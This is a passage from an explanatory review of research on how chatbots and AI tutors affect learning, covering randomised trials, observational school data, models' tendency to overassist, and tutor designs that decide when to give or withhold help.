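In several randomised experiments, people who could ask a chatbot for finished answers did worse when working alone soon afterwards than people who had practised without one. Tutors that make students do the work have a better record, and some trials found gains. But few of these experiments tested anyone a day or more after practice. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found only 20 studies of AI in education with strong causal evidence, with mixed results when students worked without the AI. By November 2026, Stanford's AI Hub for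 Education counted 52 such studies.

### Answers or hints in high school maths

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly a thousand high school maths students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The third group had only its textbook and notes. Everyone then took an exam on the same material without AI.

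During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. These are percentages of the textbook group's average, so if that group had averaged 60 marks on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

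GPT Base also solved only about half of the practice problems correctly, and most of its mistakes were in the method, not the arithmetic. Some students may have learned bad methods from it, much as people who heard false results in the 1992 timing experiment learned to move too early. The teachers' input probably made GPT Tutor more reliable, so the two tools may have differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave away answers. The trial can't fully separate the effects of these two differences, but later experiments found harm even when the chatbot had the correct answers.

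Students who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, as Soderstrom and Bjork would have expected.

### The group that fell further

Suppose we set the textbook group's average to 100 in practice and to 100 again on the exam.

| Practised with | Practice | Exam | Fall | Exam score compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 100 | 100 | 0 | |
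| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 | 65 | 17 lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 227 | about 100 | about 127 | about level |

When the AI was switched off, the tutor group's scores more than halved, falling almost twice as far as the chatbot group's. But only the chatbot group ended up scoring lower than students who had no AI. As with the golfer's phone, the fall mostly reflects how much the tool was helping, so comparing the falls alone would make the less harmful tool look worse. By the definition of dependence used here, only the plain chatbot left students dependent.

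The practice scores made the tutor look more effective than it was. Students using it did more than twice as well in practice as students using a textbook, but the two groups knew about the same amount afterwards.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) formally defines this distinction. The "tool-removal cost" is how much better people do with the tool than without it at a given moment, after the same practice. The "epistemic transfer effect" is the difference in how well people who practised in different ways later do on new material without the tool. Only the transfer effect shows whether practising with AI helped or harmed them. The falls in the table don't properly measure the tool-removal cost either, because the practice problems and the exam were different tests. To measure that cost, researchers would have to let a random half of each group use the tool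 on the exam.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over four weeks. People's accuracy rose by 21% while they discussed an item with a chatbot. Their accuracy on new items straight after these conversations was 15.3% lower in the last week than at the start. The researchers suggest that the AI may degrade people's ability to spot misinformation. But the study had no comparison group that judged news without the chatbot, so boredom or a harder set of items could also explain the decline. People's accuracy before each week's conversations didn't change significantly.

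Some AI tools improve people's work while they use them, without leaving them worse off afterward. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. When they later answered questions without it, they did no better than colleagues who had used ordinary online resources, but the paper reports no loss either.

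### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone solved twelve fraction problems, and some participants had a chatbot in a sidebar. The chatbot had been given each problem and its solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the correct answer. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. People could skip any problem. The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

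The table shows how people did on the last three problems, after Liu and colleagues had excluded those who failed basic checks.

| Experiment | People | Correct, after AI | Correct, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overestimated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a weak student could easily pass that check with a chatbot. The rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak students stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before getting any help. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points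 to 6 (0.20 standard deviations), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Over three problems, a 6-point gap is about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people.

A small loss after about fifteen minutes could matter if it built up over years, but nobody knows whether it does. The test came immediately after people lost the chatbot, so it measured performance and not necessarily learning. People were paid the same however they did, and some may have done worse because they were annoyed at losing the chatbot. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving the comparison group a sidebar that also disappeared, but it contained only solutions people had already seen, so losing it probably bothered them less.

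Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second fraction experiment how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly asked for answers got 65% of the last problems right. Those who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the comparison group. This fits the idea that copying answers harms learning, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 12% who said they didn't use it got 89% right, far more than the comparison group, although the two had practised in much the same way. The people who ignored the chatbot were probably more able or more motivated, even though scores on the short first test didn't differ significantly. Differences in ability or motivation may likewise explain some of the answer-seekers' poor results.

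*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* has the same limitation. In this 2026 experiment, people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 working programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. It tested whether they understood the concepts, could read code and could find errors in it, but didn't ask them to write any.

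According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

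Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
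| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the group without AI, and took two or three minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything. The last row is interesting because the people in it also let the AI write their code. But two people are too few to conclude much from, and here too the programmers chose their own approach.

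The recordings were also useful because, in an early pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use other help, so some of their comparison group may have cheated too. If that group cheated more on the final problems than the AI group did, the harm from the chatbot would look larger than it was.

### Tests two days and a week later

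Those programmers and the people in Liu and colleagues' experiments took their tests immediately. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports that the Turkish students took their exam in the same 90-minute session as their practice. By the standards of motor learning research, these tests came too soon to show lasting skill.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, did include a delayed test. They gave 55 computer science students three short C programming problems. Some students could use ChatGPT, and the others could search the web but not use AI. The students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the problems, and the others scored 69%. All the students then answered ten questions from memory, immediately and again 48 hours later.

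| | Problems, with help | Questions straight away | Questions 48 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 89% | 41% | 39% |
| Web search | 69% | 53% | 52% |

The gap was 12 points immediately and 13 points two days later. Both groups forgot very little in between, perhaps because answering the questions once helped them remember. The students with ChatGPT seem to have learned less to begin with, and there is no sign that they forgot faster.

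However, some of the questions were about details of the code students had submitted. On average, students with ChatGPT regarded 45% of that code as their own, compared with 81% in the other group. People naturally remember more about code they wrote themselves. A transfer test, in which everyone wrote a new program without help, would have shown more clearly how much the lost knowledge hinders a programmer.

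Other delayed tests have had different results. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier study in which AI greatly improved Python beginners' coding while they were using it but made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later. A review, *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), describes an experiment in which ordinary generative AI raised undergraduates' scores on a test they took without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there after a week. Students who had used the AI to explain concepts retained more than those who had it write for them. So even a general-purpose chatbot doesn't always weaken skills.

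### Evidence from ordinary schoolwork

Experiments last minutes or weeks, while students may use chatbots for years. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for long-term effects in records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require them to read a plot and move things around on the screen. If students were handing work to AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

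The time students spent fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students over eleven quarters, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. On placement tests, the drop appeared only when students were unsupervised.

The researchers then examined 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests, where students couldn't use AI. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem (right answers per wrong answer) fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 60% right, a 25% fall in the odds would take them to about 53%. The confidence interval is wide, ranging from a fall of half a percentage point to a fall of 14 points from the same starting point.

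This study is observational because nobody assigned students to use AI or avoid it. The researchers didn't know which students had used it. They describe the test questions as randomly assigned, but this means only that the software picked them without regard to how the student was doing. The comparison depends on the assumption that, without AI, scores on word problems and graph problems would have kept moving together.

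Something other than AI could have made word problems harder for students, such as weaker reading after pandemic school closures. Rismanchian and colleagues reply that the odds of getting word problems right rose by 85% on unsupervised tests, which they consider inconsistent with any explanation other than AI. That rise is strong evidence that students use AI when nobody is watching. It doesn't rule out poorer reading as the cause of the fall on supervised tests, because students who read less well could get the right answer from a chatbot at home. Still, the timing and the lack of any change in the youngest students' study time make AI a likely cause of at least part of the fall.

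Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 students in one Chinese county for 30 months. Students reported when they had started using AI, and the researchers compared changes in their scores with those of students who never started. After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. But scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. About 81% of the AI users finished their homework so quickly, and scored so well on it, that the AI had probably done it for them. The exam losses were concentrated among these students. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

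This evidence is also observational. Students who are losing interest in school may start using AI to get through their homework, and their exam scores would have fallen anyway. The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The 20% fall in the average exam score was 1.4 standard deviations, which would put a typical AI user below about 92% of the students who didn't use it. The researchers say that averaging scores over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread, and that the effect is about half as large when measured within subjects. That is still far larger than the 0.20 in Liu and colleagues' better fraction experiment, though six months of homework is far more exposure than fifteen minutes.

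### Trials in which students gained

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutor, in English secondary schools. Medly sets exam-style science questions, marks students' written answers and adjusts the difficulty. The researchers randomly assigned students aged about 13 to 15 either to use it for half an hour a week or to spend the same time revising however they liked. After four weeks, all the students answered five new questions in the style of the GCSE, the national exam students in England take at about 16. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the other group 11.39. The difference was equivalent to a Hedges' g of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48).

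Of the 929 students who started, 644 took the final test. The control group lost 33.2% of its students and the Medly group 27.7%. This would bias the result if Medly persuaded some students to stay who would otherwise have dropped out. They would make up about 7.6% of the Medly group that took the test. In the worst case for Medly, they were its highest scorers. Removing the top 7.6% of a bell curve lowers its average by about 0.15 standard deviations, so g would fall from 0.33 to about 0.18. Drop-out of this kind could therefore explain at most about half of the gain. The calculation doesn't cover the possibility that different sorts of students left each group for other reasons.

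The control students also revised, some of them using other learning websites, which makes the gain more convincing. But the test closely matched what Medly teaches, and the researchers didn't test anyone again later. AI marked the answers, although teachers checked the marks.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human ones, using data from 2,383 people who took a practice version of the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Participants then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos on unrelated subjects, and afterwards took a second test without help. The AI groups improved by about 6 percentage points more than the people who watched videos, or between one and a half and two more correct answers out of 27. People with human tutors improved by 0.6 points more than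 those with AI tutors. The 90% confidence interval for this difference ran from 2.2 points in favour of the human tutors to 1.0 in favour of the AI, well within the 4.1 points that the researchers had treated as too small to matter.

This design can show that AI tutoring is better than no practice, but not that it is better than practising alone, because no group worked through GRE questions with an answer key. An hour of that might have helped just as much. The test also came straight after the tutoring, when any trick a student had just learned would still be fresh. The claim that AI and human tutors are equivalent is weaker than the number of students suggests, because many students shared the same human tutor. After allowing for this, the statistical test had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, roughly the same as a comparison of two or three independent tutors.

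The strongest evidence of a gain comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish trial. University teachers designed their own AI tools, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools straight away or wait a term. The trial involved 7,200 students and measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams. Students in classes with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

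These exams were during or at the end of a full term, so they probably tested material that students had practised weeks earlier. That makes them better evidence of lasting learning than a quiz in the same session. However, the interval is wide because the researchers assigned whole classes and the learning analysis covers only 44 class-terms from the experiment itself.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to teachers designing the tools for their own students. The trial didn't compare these tools with centrally designed ones, so it can't show that this was why. Teachers may also have improved their courses in other ways while thinking about what students found hard. Most of the tools required students to attempt problems and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, which would be enough to explain the contrast with GPT Base.

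Teacher involvement alone doesn't guarantee a gain. At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned instructors to offer an AI study assistant or not (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Instructors chose its course materials and could set it to tutor students or to teach them directly. Among 2,379 undergraduates, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant in comparisons between sections of the same course. Across all courses they were 0.29 lower, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Students with the assistant also took much less part in online activities such as quizzes and discussions. Final grades can include such work, so these students may have lost marks because they did less, not because they knew less. About 74% of their requests to the assistant were for information, explanations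 or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

### Does the motor explanation fit?

The guidance hypothesis may not explain why the chatbots did harm. Reviews that pooled the movement experiments found little or no average harm from telling people their results after every attempt, while a plain chatbot did measurable harm within a single session. If both harms had the same cause, it would be odd for the chatbot's to be so much easier to find.

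The difference may be that a golfer told "You were 12 cm too far" has already hit the putt and still has to work out the next one, while a student given "*x* = 4" has nothing left to work out. A supplied answer is closer to physical guidance than to feedback, and physical guidance led to the worst retention in the 1994 experiment by Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite.

Schmidt and Bjork argued in 1992 that motor and verbal learning share some principles. They found that in both, conditions that speed up improvement during training can lead to worse long-term performance, and conditions that slow it down can help. Soderstrom and Bjork's 2015 review collects similar results from both fields. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises a well-known verbal example, an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke. People who reread a passage did better on an immediate test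 than people who had tried to recall it, but the second group remembered more later. Rereading is easy because the answer is on the page, as it is when a chatbot has just supplied it.

Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* reviews studies that support the same idea. People learn more from working out an answer than from receiving it. They also learn from failed attempts if the right answer or some instruction follows. Students who click through a tutor's hints to reach the answer learn less, so hints can become another way to copy.

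If this is right, help should do the most harm when it replaces the learner's own attempt. The chatbot studies mostly fit this. The GPT Base group did worse on the exam than students who had practiced without AI, but the GPT Tutor group didn't. In the other studies, people who mainly asked for answers, relied on the AI to write or fix their code without making sure they understood it, or rushed their homework did worse than other AI users. But only Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned people to a tool that gave answers or one that gave hints, and those tools may also have differed in accuracy.

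### Where the analogy fails

A student can learn a good deal of algebra by reading how someone else solved an equation, but nobody can learn to putt just by hearing a putt described correctly. Trattner notes that worked examples teach beginners well, especially those who explain the steps to themselves. This difference from physical guidance may be why the two programmers who had the AI write their code and then asked it questions about the code did so well. For a beginner who doesn't know where to start, a full solution may teach more than another failed attempt.

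Students also often need to be told that they are wrong. A golfer on an open green can see her ball stop short, but a student's wrong answer looks the same on the page as a right one. She can check some answers herself, for instance by putting *x* = 4 back into the equation, but an essay or a proof is harder to check. Findings about feedback that repeats what learners can already see therefore give a tutor little reason to hold back on pointing out mistakes.

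Motivation also matters differently with AI tutors, because a student decides each time whether to try a problem or ask for the answer. In the movement experiments, people mostly got whatever help the researchers had scheduled, and they still had to make the movement. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, so people give up sooner. The guidance hypothesis is about learners who lose track of their errors and doesn't cover learners who stop trying.

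The most important difference is in what counts as "the same practice" in the definition of dependence. Two golfers who each hit fifty putts have both made fifty attempts, whether or not a phone commented on them. But when two students each submit twelve fraction problems, one may have attempted all twelve while the other had a chatbot solve them. If the second student does worse alone, the simplest explanation is that she has hardly practised, and a few problems without the chatbot might do much to help her catch up.

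The guidance hypothesis is the stronger claim that constant help can weaken even learners who make every attempt themselves. None of these AI studies tested it, because none required students to try every problem and varied only how often the tutor commented on their work.

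## How can an AI tutor decide when to help and when to withdraw?

A tutor that gives answers too soon can deprive a student of practice that would have taught her something, while one that helps too late or not at all may leave her stuck, waste her time or make her give up. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied tutoring software, called this the assistance dilemma in 2007. *Assistance dilemma*, an article from LearnLab, an American centre for research on learning, argues that neither side will win the old debate between direct instruction and discovery. The right amount of help depends on what the student is supposed to learn and how much of it she already knows.

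A tutor therefore has to estimate what a student knows, and its own help makes that harder. If she solves an equation after three hints, she hasn't shown that she can solve one alone.

### Estimating mastery

Software tutors could make such estimates long before language models existed, because students entered each step in a form that the software could mark. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these tutors. QUADRATIC gave less help after a correct move and more after a further request, and Ecolab did the same with five levels of help. Both follow a rule that researchers took from watching good human tutors, to help more after a failure and less after a success.

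The Cognitive Tutors that Koedinger and Aleven worked with use a finer measure. For each skill, they keep a running probability that the student has learned it. Suppose the skill is subtracting the same number from both sides of an equation, and the tutor starts at 40%. It allows a 10% chance that a student who has the skill slips, and a 20% chance that one who lacks it guesses right. (These figures are only for illustration.) If she gets the step right, Bayes' rule gives

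new probability = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

The tutor then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill on this step. If that chance is 10%, the estimate rises to 0.775. A second correct step raises it to about 0.95 and a third to 0.99. A mistake on the second step would instead lower it to 0.37. Cognitive Tutors count a request for a hint as a mistake, so hints don't make a student look more skilled than she is.

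A tutor can use such an estimate to decide when to fade its help. Researchers at the University of Freiburg and in Pittsburgh tested this with worked examples, which are problems with the solution already filled in. As a student's record on a skill improved, the tutor left the step that used it for her to do, and if her record got worse, the tutor filled the step in again. The team reported in 2010 that students learned more this way than when help faded on a fixed schedule, in both a laboratory experiment and a classroom experiment.

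The method needs somebody to list the skills and program the software to recognise each step. A student can type anything into a chat window, so a tutor built on a language model has to judge for itself whether she needs help.

### What language models do by default

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how models decide when to help if nobody sets rules for them. The student was a small language model that wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 problems in maths, code debugging and brain teasers. Four larger models took turns as the teacher. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send its one message, after which the student carried on alone.

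The teachers stepped in on 90% of problems, on average after seeing only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually interrupted before they had seen 100 characters, about one sentence. Even when the student was on its way to a right answer, they interrupted on 98% and 100% of problems, respectively.

In a second condition, the teachers saw the whole attempt and whether it was correct before deciding whether to step in. They stepped in on 54% of problems, on average 56% of the way through the attempt. The student got 43% of the problems right without help, and the teachers almost never interrupted those, so they must have helped on roughly nine in ten of the problems it got wrong. The models therefore helped where help was needed when they had full information, whereas most of them had acted as though every student was about to fail when they didn't.

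People facing the same uncertainty waited longer than the models did. Teo and colleagues had 50 people act as the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers, using the same student's reasoning. The table compares them with the models on those 30 puzzles.

| Teacher | What the teacher saw | Stepped in | Point in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Reasoning as it appeared | 74% | 74% |
| People | Whole attempt first | 79% | 63% |
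| Models | Reasoning as it appeared | 94% | 24% |
| Models | Whole attempt first | 71% | 57% |

People also revealed less of the solution than the models did. When they watched the reasoning as it appeared, they gave the full solution in 5% of their messages, compared with 14% for the models, and came close to giving it in another 30%, compared with 45%. They were more likely than the models to say only that a path was wrong, or to suggest looking at the puzzle differently. But they still interrupted on 37% of the puzzles the student would have solved alone, and did so just as often when they had seen the whole attempt. Some of those messages were praise.

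This is good evidence of how the models behave but weak evidence of how their behaviour affects learners. The student was software, so it couldn't get bored, feel rescued or forget by the next day. Teo and colleagues found that the teacher's message didn't reliably help the student with a related problem. But the student kept nothing between problems except a transcript the researchers gave it, and a transcript of its own unaided attempt made no difference either. The human comparison used 25 paid online participants per condition, each doing six puzzles, and professional algebra teachers might act differently.

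Stepping in early helped students' immediate scores. The messages turned a wrong answer into a right one 25.5% of the time and a right one into a wrong one 5.4% of the time. Training a model to be useful on the current question could therefore encourage it to step in early. Asking the models to intervene only if truly necessary gave similar results, so designers who want a tutor to hold back probably need more specific rules.

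### A ladder of help

Hou and colleagues wrote such rules for CoMeT, a tutor for beginners in Python programming. Many AI tutors have a fixed limit on how much help they give, such as never writing code. CoMeT's limit changes, so it may eventually write the whole program, but only after the learner has had to face the decisions the program depends on.

The researchers began by listing those decisions for each task. One task is a bus-fare calculator. A child under 13 or a passenger aged 60 or over pays $0.60, and everyone else pays $1.40. Travel before 9am or from 5pm costs an adult $0.30 more, and a stored-value card takes $0.20 off. The instructions leave some decision points for the learner to notice, such as whether exactly 9:00 counts as peak time.

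For whichever decision the learner is stuck on, CoMeT has a ladder of help:

1. It names the decision and points to where the answer lies.
2. It asks the same question again, with a hint that narrows it.
3. It works through a similar case from another problem and asks her to apply it to her own.
4. It concedes, by making that one decision for her, explaining why, and building with it.

The tutor moves up a rung each time the learner doesn't use the help. When she does use it, which Hou and colleagues call take-up, the tutor goes straight back to the first rung for whatever comes next. Requests for hints and requests for code are counted together, so she can't return to the first rung by changing how she asks. Factual questions that the tutor can simply answer don't count.

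Suppose a beginner has written in her plan that peak time is before 9, and she asks the tutor to write the program. The tutor replies that it can't until it knows what happens at exactly 9:00, and points her to the word "before" in her own rule. She types "just write it". She hasn't used the hint, so the tutor gives slightly more help by asking a smaller question, whether 9:00 is before 9. She says she doesn't know.

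On the third rung, the tutor tells her about a shop that delivers free on orders above $50. The shop charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50, because "above" excludes $50. The tutor asks what that means for her rule, and she answers that 9:00 must be off-peak. The tutor then returns to the first rung and asks about the next open decision, perhaps whether the card discount can take a fare below zero. If she had still been lost, the tutor would have told her that it was treating 9:00 as off-peak, explained why, and carried on.

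The paper is inconsistent about when the tutor concedes. The main text describes three asks before the concession, but in the appendix's instructions for each rung, the tutor goes from the first ask to the parallel case and then concedes. In the printed algorithm, only take-up resets the count, so if a learner went through the whole ladder on one decision without taking anything up, the tutor would concede the next one immediately.

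### How 131 adults got on

Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with two other tutors that ran on the same language model. One answered every question and wrote code on request. The other only asked questions, unless the learner said she was giving up or had gone several rounds without progress. Each of 131 adults did three tasks, one with each tutor, in a balanced order. The table shows averages for each task session, with effort and frustration rated from 1 to 5.

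| | Answers on request | Only asks questions | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Messages the learner sent | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Sessions where the learner asked the tutor to build | 51% | 24% | 50% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote | 15.4 | 4.5 | 25.3 |
| Sessions where the tutor surrendered the full answer | 60% | 16% | 6% |

People worked about as hard with CoMeT as with the tutor that only asked questions, and were less frustrated. The difference was significant but modest, at 0.29 points on a five-point scale. However, when the researchers asked which of the three tutors had been most frustrating, 40 people named CoMeT and 40 named the question-only tutor.

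In the last row, CoMeT surrendered the full answer in one session in sixteen, and the question-only tutor in one in six. For these two tutors, "surrendered" means that the learner triggered the rule for people who are giving up or getting nowhere, so the low figure is good evidence that fewer people gave up with CoMeT. It is weaker evidence of who did the work, because CoMeT wrote more code than the tutor that answered everything and put complete programs into the chat about as often (0.89 times a session, compared with 0.84).

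The experiment had no unaided test, immediate or delayed. Everyone used all three tutors in one sitting, and the analysis included only people whose programs passed on all three tasks. The effect of CoMeT on people's ability to program is therefore unknown. People said they understood their finished programs better after CoMeT than after the question-only tutor, but learners' judgements of their own understanding are unreliable. Hou and colleagues say the next study should give a delayed test without the tool after a whole course.

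### When is it safe to withdraw?

Under the older rule, a tutor reduces help after success, meaning a correct answer to the tutor's question. CoMeT's learners often ignored the question and instead fixed the plan, pasted in some code, or typed that everything was fine.

CoMeT used up to three stages to decide whether such a turn counted as take-up. It first looked for word patterns that the researchers had written for each decision. If those were inconclusive, the language model gave a one-word answer on whether the learner had resolved the difficulty. If that was unclear too, CoMeT counted a long enough message as take-up, on the assumption that someone who writes a lot is working.

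The tutor faded its help 551 times. The researchers classified 515 of these occasions by what the learner had just done, and only 282 (55%) followed an answer to the question. To see whether fading had been a mistake, they checked how often the tutor later had to concede decisions that were still open when it faded its help.

| What the learner had just done | Open decisions later conceded |
|---|---|
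| Explained the decision | 30% |
| Pasted a plan or program | 26% |
| Said it was fine | 20% |
| Asked the tutor to build | 34% |
| Wrote about a different decision | 65% |

Length and detail made little difference. It mattered more whether the learner was addressing the decision the tutor had asked about, and Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor should check for this before it withdraws. The 65% comes from only 20 open decisions, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. Across all turns, the figure was 40% for those that missed the decision and 29% for those that addressed it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 22 percentage points for the difference.

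A tutor's concession is also an imperfect sign that it withdrew too early. A learner who types "it's fine" and drops the matter gives the tutor no reason to concede, whether or not she has understood. That could be why the replies with the least content appear the safest. Asking her about a new case, such as the fare at exactly 5pm, would show whether she can now make that kind of decision unaided.

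Naming the decision was often enough. People took up the first ask 37% of the time, the second 27.5% and the third 21.8%. If everyone stayed through all three asks, about 36% of difficulties would end in a concession (0.63 × 0.725 × 0.782). A designer could use fewer asks without losing much, because later asks help fewer people and each one tries their patience.

### Learners who go elsewhere

The main objection to this approach is that students can refuse to use the tutor. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), a physics teacher describes building a chatbot that asked students questions, for a class of about fifteen. It was excellent for students who wanted to understand but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". Hou and colleagues cite a study in which pupils with a question-only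 tutor at first did the minimum and later refused to use it.

The largest study of this problem let students decide when to see the solution. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave a large programming course an AI assistant that explained ideas but wouldn't write code unless the student pressed a button marked "See Solution". Of the 885 students who took part, 440 pressed it on at least one of three problems, and 122 (14%) pressed it on all three.

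Half the class switched off the chatbot's limits, but the set-up encouraged this, so it is weak evidence against limits. The lecturer had told students they were welcome to use every feature, and the first task told them to ask the chatbot for code, which it would refuse to write, with the button to remove the limits close by. The unrestricted assistant could also see the problem description, which the restricted one couldn't, so students who pressed the button got a better-informed tutor as well as one more willing to help. They gave curiosity, time pressure and needing help as reasons. The other half of the class never pressed the button, although they were free to.

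Students who pressed the button for a solution on all three problems averaged 66 in the course's supervised exams, and those who never pressed it averaged 73. Students who used it once or twice averaged 72 and 73, about the same as those who never did. Students chose whether to press the button, so the gap is probably mostly because weaker students, whom a tutor most needs to keep, wanted solutions more.

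Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026, *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*) randomly assigned 132 programming students to four versions of an assistant. Each version either replied only with questions or gave short direct explanations, and either could or couldn't see the problem and the student's code. None would write a full solution. Students rated the version that asked questions and could see the problem and code as significantly less helpful for finishing the tasks (3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others). Seven of its 30 students (23%) admitted using another chatbot, compared with 9–15% in the other groups, but a difference that size could easily be chance.

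The tutor was less welcome when it could see more, perhaps because students find it more annoying to get only questions from something that can plainly see their mistake. The study can't confirm this guess, but it does suggest that brief explanations may keep more students using the tutor than questions alone. It probably also underestimates how many leave, because the researchers excluded anyone who hadn't used the assistant at all.

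Some apparent shortcuts may be useful. Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026), in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, watched 12 Chinese students use an AI maths tutor for 12 days while they prepared for the high school entrance exam. Under time pressure, the students resisted long question-and-answer dialogues. They often looked at the final answer first, to check their own working and decide whether the explanation was worth reading.

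A student who looks at the answer after trying the problem gets knowledge of results and still has to find her mistake, but one who looks first has nothing left to work out. The tutor in this study showed the final answer to both. A tutor could instead ask for the student's own answer first, then tell her at once whether it is right. This takes a few seconds and gives her less reason to open another tab. The study did not test learning, so nobody knows whether answer-checking helped these 12 students.

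The physics teacher gave up on controlling what happens outside class and changed the assessment. Students can use AI to produce their simulations, but each has to defend the work in a one-to-one conversation. A student who knows she will have to explain her program has a reason to let the tutor make her think. Similarly, expecting a test may have steered people away from the live display in the grip-force experiment.

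### Tutors that speak without being asked

A student who doesn't notice her mistake won't ask for help with it. A proactive tutor watches her work and speaks first, but it risks behaving like the models in Teo and colleagues' experiment.

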